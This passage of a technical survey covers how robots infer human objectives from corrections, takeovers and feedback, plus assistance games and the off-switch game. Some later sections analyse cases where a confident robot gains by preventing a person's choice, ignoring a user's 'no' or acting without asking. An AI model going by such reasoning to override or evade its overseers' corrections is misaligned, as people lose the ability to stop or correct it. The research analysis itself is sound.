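Both rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this fails. Two arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. A person can move only one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm away from the wet area squeezes or stretches the bag. The next push, on the second arm, restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone learns that the person doesn't mind damaging the groceries. Waiting for the final trajectory doesn't solve the problem, because it still includes parts from before the person had fixed everything, and by then the task is over.

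Li and colleagues score the sequence as a whole. For each candidate reward function, the robot adds up the rewards of all the bent paths, giving recent ones more weight, and subtracts the person's effort. Call the result D(θ). It then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that any sequence with the same number of pushes could have reached under that reward:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)).

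A reward function is plausible if the person's pushes come close to the best that someone with that reward could have done. A reward function that favors handling the bag carefully therefore stays plausible when the pushes squeeze the bag a little, as long as no better sequence of pushes existed. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the robot calculates D* for a set of candidate reward functions before the task begins.

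Nine people corrected two real Franka arms five times each, and the robot had to identify their assigned objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections and 53% when it used only the final trajectory. When it treated the corrections as independent, it was right 31% of the time, about what guessing would achieve (33%). In a separate browser task with 15 people and simulated robots, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence with one robot to correct, but much less informative with two. The advantage of using the sequence therefore seems to depend on whether people can correct everything at once.

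### What the timing of a takeover reveals

In a takeover, the person temporarily controls the robot. The robot can learn by copying the person's actions during these periods, as in HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in. (In other systems, the robot decides when to request help.) But this ignores most of the recording. If a user watches the arm for a minute and takes over for five seconds of that time, the other 55 seconds also provide some evidence of what the user finds acceptable.

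*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning, a method in which the robot learns both from when a person intervenes and from when they don't. The robot assumes that whatever it did while the person left it alone was good enough. When the person steps in, it assumes that it had reached a bad state and that the person's actions show a nearly optimal way back. These assumptions constrain the robot's estimate of how good each action is in each state. In a driving task, the robot learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples. However, the robot learns only which behaviour people tolerate, not which is best.

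How much a lack of intervention reveals depends on how easy it is to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this in a model of the person's decision:

P(takeover) = F(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

F is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of taking over. The person has to act before seeing the robot's next move, so the "expected value" depends on what they think the robot will do. They are more likely to step in if they expect it to hit a jar, and more likely still if the jar is glass rather than plastic.

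Suppose the coffee arm is heading straight for the laptop and the user expects it to continue. The detour is better by one point for the careful user, but the gap is zero for the hurried user because the robot is already doing the right thing. If the effort of taking over is c = 1, the careful user takes over with probability 0.50 and the hurried user with probability 0.16. A takeover raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the user is careful from 0.50 to 0.76, and silence lowers it to 0.37. If taking over requires much more effort, such as crossing the room, and c = 3, silence lowers the estimate only to 0.49, so the robot should conclude very little from it.

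MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the person's expectations of the robot, to fit the record of when the person stepped in and what they did. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it on a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The starting policy could not do the task, but after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time. Methods based on imitation improved little. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network did.

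Its main weakness, which Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge, is that it uses only the current state, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. Other methods make a similar simplification. In the simulations in *RLIF* (2023), for example, experts step in with a fixed probability when the robot's action is worse than theirs by more than a set amount, though the paper warns that real people may behave differently.

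Recent data suggest that people take over when a robot stops making progress. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm in three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in, but before takeovers the robot had stopped making progress, or had lost progress, over the preceding steps. The team then built simulated supervisors that respond to stalled progress and used them to rank six learning methods. The ranking exactly matched the one from real people, unlike the rankings from two other kinds of simulated supervisor. This evidence is limited, however, because the team compared only six methods and had tuned the simulated supervisors on real data.

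Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use the moments before a correction as training data. They took 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects, and turned each into a set of comparisons. They treated the person's path after the intervention as better than the one the robot had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matched points. For the moments before the intervention, they tried assuming either that each moment was worse than the one before or that the robot's behaviour improved to a peak and then got worse. They then trained a neural network on these comparisons to score the robot's behaviour.

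Nobody can observe a person's true scores, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested how well the network predicted where the person wanted the object to go and how soon they would step in. The table gives average errors from the runs used to choose between versions. The goal error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a target centred on the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Source of comparisons | Goal error | Timing error |
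|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

How people corrected the robot was most informative about the goal, and what happened just before the correction was most informative about timing. A version that combined matched points with steady decline was not significantly different from the best single method for either goal or timing. It beat a method adapted from MILE on both (p < 0.001) and did about as well with people whose corrections were not in the training data. Shuffling the order of the scores worsened the timing predictions of five of the six methods, which supports the idea that people respond to a trend.

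Two features of the tests limit how far the results apply to a working robot. Every recording ended in a correction, so the network only had to predict when someone would step in, not whether they would. It also received the true goal when it predicted the timing. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

### Takeovers as training data for large models

The largest systems use takeovers mainly to improve a policy, not to infer what a person cares about. Copying people's corrections is risky because they are often imperfect. In the data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, takeover actions were further from optimal than ordinary demonstrations. They could also follow a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. A policy that copies both strategies may switch between them.

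Reinforcement learning can use a takeover without assuming that the person's actions were correct. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which a robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises while a person watches. The person can take over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions. The robot learns from both its own attempts and the takeovers, and a trained classifier gives it a reward only when the task is complete. The tasks included fitting a timing belt, assembling parts of a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower.

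After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all tasks. Their success rate was on average 101% higher than with imitation from the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. Later work uses the same approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, combines 20 demonstrations with supervised practice on five tasks, some of them with deformable objects.

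Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied the idea to a general-purpose VLA called π*0.6. They trained it in a repeated cycle in which the robot attempts a task, a person labels the attempt as a success or failure, and experts may take over to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and its predictions are used to judge whether each action helped more than expected. The VLA then trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra input that marks which actions were better than expected. To get good behaviour, the user sets this input to "better".

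The gains in speed and reliability on its hardest tasks were large enough for practical use. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These results come from demonstrations, practice and takeovers combined, so they don't show how much the takeovers contributed. The reward depends on whether the task succeeded and how long it took, so an arm that delivers the coffee quickly by passing over the laptop would earn a high reward. A user's takeover may teach the policy to steer around the laptop, but the reward still doesn't account for it.

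Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for every step under human control, which encourages it to explore what the person did without having to copy it exactly. A simple bonus would be dangerous because reinforcement learning passes credit back to earlier actions, so an arm carrying coffee could learn to head for the laptop to make the user take over. Q-OIL prevents this by estimating future rewards with a separate network trained without the bonus. In simulation without this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew. The bonus also fades by itself, because takeovers become rarer as the robot improves.

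Experiments with two-armed tasks used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained VLA and compared it with reinforcement learning plus copying of the takeovers. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the alternative never did. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for the alternative, a difference that could be due to chance. Q-OIL needed fewer takeovers in both tasks. In three tasks on a single Franka arm, it raised success rates by 10–50% over other methods with almost 30% less human effort, but one person provided all the corrections. HIL-SERL's method failed to learn within the shorter training time of these experiments, so its near-perfect results depend on enough practice.

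## Feedback the robot's model cannot explain

The methods so far assume that one of the robot's candidate reward functions is right and that people choose roughly as the noisy-rational model predicts. If either assumption fails, the robot's model is *misspecified*. Bayes' rule cannot detect this because it only compares the candidates with each other, so one can be rated most probable even if all are wrong.

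The robot at the coffee table may have no feature for laptops, so no choice of weights describes what the careful user wants. It may have the feature but misjudge how people choose, for instance by treating a clumsy demonstration as a precise one. Or it may have the right features and a good model of the person and still learn the wrong reward from a coincidence in the data. If the laptop stood on the left in every scene, a reward for keeping right would predict the user's answers just as well as a penalty for passing over laptops.

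### When a feature is missing

In the earlier example, the careful user's push around the laptop changed two weights. A robot without a laptop feature can only change the length weight, and the same push moves it from −1 to +0.2. The robot now acts as though the user likes long journeys, and it takes the detour even when the table is empty.

More feedback can make the robot more confident in a mistaken belief. Suppose it considers two kinds of user, one who prefers short paths by one point and one who prefers long paths by one point, and starts out 95% sure that the user is the first kind. With β = 1, each push towards the detour multiplies the odds of the second kind by e. After six trips past the laptop, the robot is more than 95% sure that the user prefers long paths, so it has little reason to defer to the user about the route.

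*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same error on a real robot arm. A person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

### Checking whether any candidate fits

Until now, β has been a fixed number that says how reliably a person chooses. In the journal version of this work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β together with the weights:

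P(θ, β | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) · P(θ, β).

If some weights explain the person's behaviour well, those weights gain probability at a high β. If none do, the behaviour looks random under all of them, and the low values of β gain probability instead. Near β = 0 the model predicts the same behaviour whatever the weights are, so the robot learns almost nothing about them. (For β to be comparable between candidates, the weights must have a fixed overall size.)

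Suppose the careful user demonstrates the detour on six trips with a laptop on the table and the short path on six trips without one. In the length-only robot's model, the user chose each path equally often under the same conditions, so the best-fitting β is 0 and the robot's belief about length does not change. But if all the trips had included a laptop, the user would have taken the detour every time. A preference for long paths would then fit perfectly at a high β, and the robot would not detect that its model was wrong.

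Bobu and colleagues found both outcomes with real people. Twelve participants guided a seven-joint JACO arm as it carried coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When participants were protecting the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and when participants were keeping the cup away from themselves, its belief stayed spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

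The researchers then repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from one of these that the laptop was what mattered. Other participants took a path that did not avoid the laptop, and when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low again.

The check can also raise a false alarm. When the goal was to keep the cup close to the table, the path the robot scored best dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt at the goal, even though the robot's model included that goal. The 12 demonstrations together did identify the right weights.

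### A version fast enough for pushes

Updating a full belief over weights and β takes too long while someone is touching the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues instead ask how much of the push was wasted if the person really wanted the change in features that it caused:

β̂ = k / (2 · (|u|² − |u*|²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and k is the number of directions in which a push can vary. Suppose the robot's model includes height but not laptops, and k = 2. If the user pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, the gentlest push with the same effect on height is 3 units down, so β̂ = 2 / (2 · (10 − 9)) = 1. If the user pushes 3 down and 4 sideways, β̂ falls to 2 / (2 · (25 − 9)) ≈ 0.06, because someone who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push so far to the side.

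The robot then makes the usual update, scaled by w, the probability that its features explain the push:

θ ← θ + α · w · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

To relate β̂ to this probability, the team told 12 people what to correct and collected single pushes from them. They then varied which features the robot had. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When the robot lacked that feature, β̂ was usually near zero, but the push still changed the robot's other features enough to mislead an ordinary update.

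Another 12 people then corrected the arm as it worked. It carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two, and its model lacked the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, the scaled update brought the motion closer to the desired one than the ordinary update did (p = 0.001). When the model had the feature, the two updates did about equally well (p = 0.9991).

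Participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding them or at doing the task. This is expected, since a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still doesn't do what the person wanted. For shared tasks, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification. It could also learn the feature it lacks.

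### Adding the missing feature

One way to do this is to teach the feature separately from its weight. In 2021 Bobu and others had people guide the arm from a place where the feature was strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it was weak. A neural network learned a function that decreases along such paths, and the robot added this function to its list of features. The person does not have to name the feature, but each new feature needs its own demonstrations.

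Language can be quicker. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), published in October by a team from MIT and New York University, presents FLEX, which edits the feature list in response to typed corrections. Suppose the user types that the robot should not spill coffee on the laptop. FLEX makes up to three changes:

1. It asks a language model whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
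2. The model states the purpose behind the correction and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it. Distance to the laptop may become distance to electronic devices.
3. The model goes through the list and masks, or removes, features that are irrelevant to the task.

The correction affects only which features are on the list. The robot still learns their weights from demonstrations, using the noisy-rational model. In *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), Nathan Dennler, one of FLEX's developers, says a language model can generalise from laptops to phones because people have often written online about liquids ruining their devices.

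A sequence of five scenes shows why a robot may need all three operations. First, the user sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it, so FLEX adds a useless feature. Then a laptop appears, and FLEX adds a feature for that too. In the third scene, the bowl overlaps with the laptop and the robot moves the cup towards them, until the user says to ignore the bowl and FLEX masks its feature. In the fourth, a phone overlaps with the laptop. The arm avoids both, so the user sees nothing wrong, although the robot has no feature for phones. The problem becomes visible only in the last scene, when the laptop is gone and the arm puts the phone at risk. FLEX then broadens the laptop feature to cover all electronics.

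The team first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid, in seven scenarios that required different combinations of edits. They compared it with three alternatives: ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds features; a method that starts from a long list of features and only masks them; and a single request to the language model for a complete new list. All four methods used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, and the last column shows the mean over all seven scenarios.

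| Method | Needs adding | Needs broadening | Needs masking | Needs all three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Masking only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In a separate check of 105 trials per operation, the language model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials when adding, 5.7% when broadening and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit.

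The team tested FLEX and other methods on a simulated Franka arm, using five-scene sequences in which the arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects or a bowling ball past fragile ones. FLEX learned the reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they added irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections to the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than the masking method only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). Ease of use did not differ significantly between the methods. In a later offline test, the team combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical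 Franka, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

The tests made the language model's job easier than it would be in a home. Participants saw the ideal path beside the robot's and worked towards preferences the team chose. The description of each scene also listed the objects' properties, including "electronic" for both the laptop and the phone, so FLEX only had to pick the right property from a list. The team notes that FLEX relies on common sense and fails when a preference is personal or unusual. FLEX also doesn't account for how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away from the laptop" would not change the weight given to the laptop. Nobody has tested FLEX with people correcting a physical robot as it learns.

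### When the model of the person is wrong

A complete feature list doesn't help if the robot misreads people's choices, and no model of human choice is perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error in the model can distort the reward the robot infers.

One proof shows how bad the worst case can be. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the robot's model, but from whom the robot infers weights with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording. Such a person might favour a push of exactly 3.217 units but not one of 3.218, which is unrealistic.

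Hong and colleagues therefore also proved a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) · average error in the human model.

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual choice probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action likely again. The assumption holds in the coffee table example, where a heavier penalty on laptops never makes the straight path more attractive. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

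The result gives an upper bound on the error, and that bound can be very large. For a person who misjudges what their actions will do, the bound on the model's error contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on future rewards at each step. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000. A better model lowers the upper bound, but the theorem doesn't imply that every improvement makes the inferred reward more accurate.

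In experiments, the inferred reward did become more accurate as the robot's model of the person improved. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a lunar landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward fell as the team moved the robot's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy. However, the robot had to infer only a single number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, so it had little chance of mistaking one feature for another.

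The noisy-rational model may be far from how someone chooses. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan and others found that wrongly assuming this model harmed inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. One of their simulated people looks at most four steps ahead, and so heads for a nearby reward without seeing one further away. A robot that assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one, even if it is.

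### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A robot can improve its model of a person without identifying every bias. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate a separate rationality level, β, for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They give the person a known reward to pursue, record what the person does and choose the β that makes this behaviour most probable. In grid-world simulations, the robot learned rewards about as well with the fitted values as with the true ones. When the simulated person was very noisy, it learned much better with the fitted values than with a default of β = 1.

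Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the careful user answers "straight" by mistake. The robot's probability that the user is careful starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.27 if the robot assumes β = 1, or to 0.05 if it assumes β = 3. In general, the probability the robot assigns to a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the user never makes mistakes, a β that is too low only makes the robot learn more slowly. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

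The fitted β also affects what the robot should ask for. When simulated people were reliable, demonstrations carried the most information. When they were very noisy, comparisons carried more, even when both kinds of feedback had the same β, because someone choosing almost at random among thousands of paths will usually pick one that reveals little. The advice to collect demonstrations first therefore applies only when the person is reliable enough for a demonstration to be informative. Otherwise, the robot may do better to ask another question.

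Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback. But the method used 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards to fit β, and only five to learn each new reward. It also depends on people being able to pursue a reward someone else gave them.

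Fitting β helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, though often much less than a correct model of the bias would have. It made no difference for those who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward to the next, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to another.

A low β can mean that the person finds the controls difficult or has a bias, or that the robot's model lacks a feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. Calibrating with a known reward could help. If someone demonstrates that reward precisely but looks erratic when showing what they want, the controls are probably not the problem.

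### Right answers for the wrong reason

A learned reward can also predict people's answers very well and still produce bad behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. The answers came from a known reward, and the networks had all the information needed to recover it. The team then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

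| Task | New preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the policies had done what they were trained to do. In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference becomes negative behind the mouth and keeps falling as the spoon moves further back, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

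High accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem, because those comparisons came from the same kinds of attempt as the training data. Optimising the reward then led the robot into situations that neither set contained. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

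Extra information made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. It learned to reward folding the arm and spinning. The more of these irrelevant features Tien and colleagues removed, the better the robot performed. A designer who includes every feature a person might care about, to avoid missing any, therefore gives the robot more coincidences to learn. More varied comparisons can help separate causes from coincidences, and masking, as in FLEX, removes some of the irrelevant features beforehand.

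### Do large models make named features unnecessary?

The evidence from 2026 only partly supports the idea that large pretrained models solve the problem of missing features. They might help because a network that scores camera images doesn't use a list of features, so no one can leave the laptop off it. Large pretrained models also encode a lot of information about laptops and coffee.

An object can be visible to a reward model and still have little effect on its score. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, every drawer was visible to the reward model, but its scores barely distinguished the right one from the wrong one. Naming what matters also helped a large model in work by Torne and colleagues. Their robots did much better when people compared attempts on named criteria than when people gave overall judgements.

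FLEX shows that a language model can propose features and write their code, which used to be an engineer's job. The model was much less reliable when it had to do this in a single request, scoring 0.64 in the scenario that only required adding one feature. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may need less guidance.

Larger models also make missing features harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more reward functions a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit a given demonstration by accident. The robot then needs more varied feedback before a low β reveals the problem. If the features are named in a list, a person can still check it for gaps. When the phone overlapped with the laptop, the arm's path looked right, but anyone reading the list could have seen that it did not include phones.

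## Deferring to a person when the objective is uncertain

In most of the methods so far, a robot gathers evidence from a person, updates its belief and then decides what to do. It can also *defer*, leaving the decision to the person by asking, waiting or letting the person stop it. A robot that is unsure of its objective can have a reason to defer even if nobody programmed it to obey, because the person has information it lacks. The mathematical argument for this is short, but it depends on several assumptions that can fail.

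### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot as two players in a game, now called an *assistance game*. Both players act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, such as a list of feature weights, that only the person knows. The robot starts with a belief about θ and updates that belief by watching the person.

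The robot's goal is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, without adopting the person's desires as its own. If someone wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

Because the players share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. In one example, they make paperclips worth θ points each and staples worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 points by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 points more.

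Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if they were alone, which can make a robot impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants shape A, which needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. When the person places a block at the side, the robot calculates that someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the odds on A double. But if the robot was initially 70% sure of B, its belief in A rises only from 30% to 46%, and it completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top instead would make the robot surer of B, so the person cannot prevent the mistake at this point.

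A robot that expects the person to teach it can draw a stronger conclusion. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces the best joint strategy in games where both players can work out which action stands for which goal. They tested it only on the block-building task, and other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach.

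Assistance games are hard to solve in general. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational person. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied players who learn over many rounds. Their algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint strategy, and they proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Approximate methods can already handle large problems. AssistanceZero, cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025), helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

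### The off-switch result

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply this idea to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The argument has four premises:

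1. The robot scores every option by its value to the person.
2. The robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.
3. The person knows U and allows the action only if U is at least 0.
4. Waiting costs nothing, and the action is worth just as much afterwards.

By the first premise, acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's belief, and switching off is worth 0. Without the person's help, the robot can therefore expect max(E[U], 0). By the third and fourth, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person turns every harmful outcome into 0. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

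E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and with the second premise it is strictly better. If the robot would otherwise have acted, waiting lets the person prevent harmful actions. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, waiting lets the person allow beneficial ones.

The result depends on the link between the person's decision and U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would never be better than choosing the better of acting and stopping. The result also depends on the robot being uncertain about U, because a robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting. If such a robot thinks the person might make the wrong choice, it does better by preventing that choice.

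### What a question is worth

Suppose boxes block the detour at the coffee table, so the arm can deliver the cup only by passing over the laptop. The delivery is worth +10 to the hurried user and −40 to the careful one. The robot is 70% sure it is serving the hurried user.

Suppose a robot is 70% sure that it should deliver a coffee. Delivering it is worth 10 if that is right and −40 if it is wrong, and doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of delivering without asking is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If the robot asks first and the user always answers correctly, it delivers the coffee only when that is right, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. If the robot is 95% sure, delivering without asking is worth 7.5, and asking is worth 9.5 minus the same penalty.

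Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer one time in five. At 95%, asking is worth

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2,

which is less than 7.5, so the robot should act without asking.

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Do nothing | Ask a reliable user | Ask a user who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −5 | 0 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

The robot should still ask the same unreliable user when it is 70% confident. At 95%, asking stops being worthwhile once the user errs more than about 17% of the time, even if there is no penalty for asking. If the robot loses 3 points for each interruption, it should ask a reliable user at 70% but not at 95%, where the answer adds only 2 points.

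If the user is reliable and the robot would otherwise act, the robot should ask when the chance of harm exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for the harm. With a penalty of 1 point per question, the arm should ask if the chance that it is serving the careful user is above 1/40, or 2.5%. One of the methods in *PACT* (2026) uses a threshold of this form. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that, in general, the best rule also accounts for the other decision-maker's accuracy, so it does not simply defer wherever uncertainty is highest. The same survey treats when to ask as a stopping problem. If the arm watches for longer, it may find that it doesn't need to ask, but it may also spill the coffee before asking.

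Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included human error in their original analysis. They assume a noisily rational person and a bell-shaped belief about U with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² · s − |μ| · P(override),

where s is the average increase in the chance that the person allows the action for each extra point of U. An override means that the person rejects the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random, and the first is what it gains because they depend on U. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task and a passenger whose decisions are nearly random, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

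In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty about the objective matched the evidence. Making them more uncertain than that strengthened their incentive to defer to a person but reduced the value they produced, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

A robot that is confident in its plan, on the other hand, should ask only if the user's answers are almost always right. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user first is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant should book without asking.

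Neth also separates deferring from learning. A robot that defers must follow the user's answer, while one that only listens can ignore it. In the coffee example, suppose the robot is 95% sure that the delivery is good, and the user, who errs one time in five, says "no". The robot's belief falls to 83%, but delivering the coffee is still worth an expected 1.3 points. A robot that only listens should therefore deliver it whatever the user says. Free information can't lower the expected reward of a robot that is certain to use it correctly, but this doesn't imply that the robot will obey.

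### Following orders or inferring what they mean

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order in every round. One always follows the order. The other infers the person's reward weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under those weights, even if the person ordered something else.

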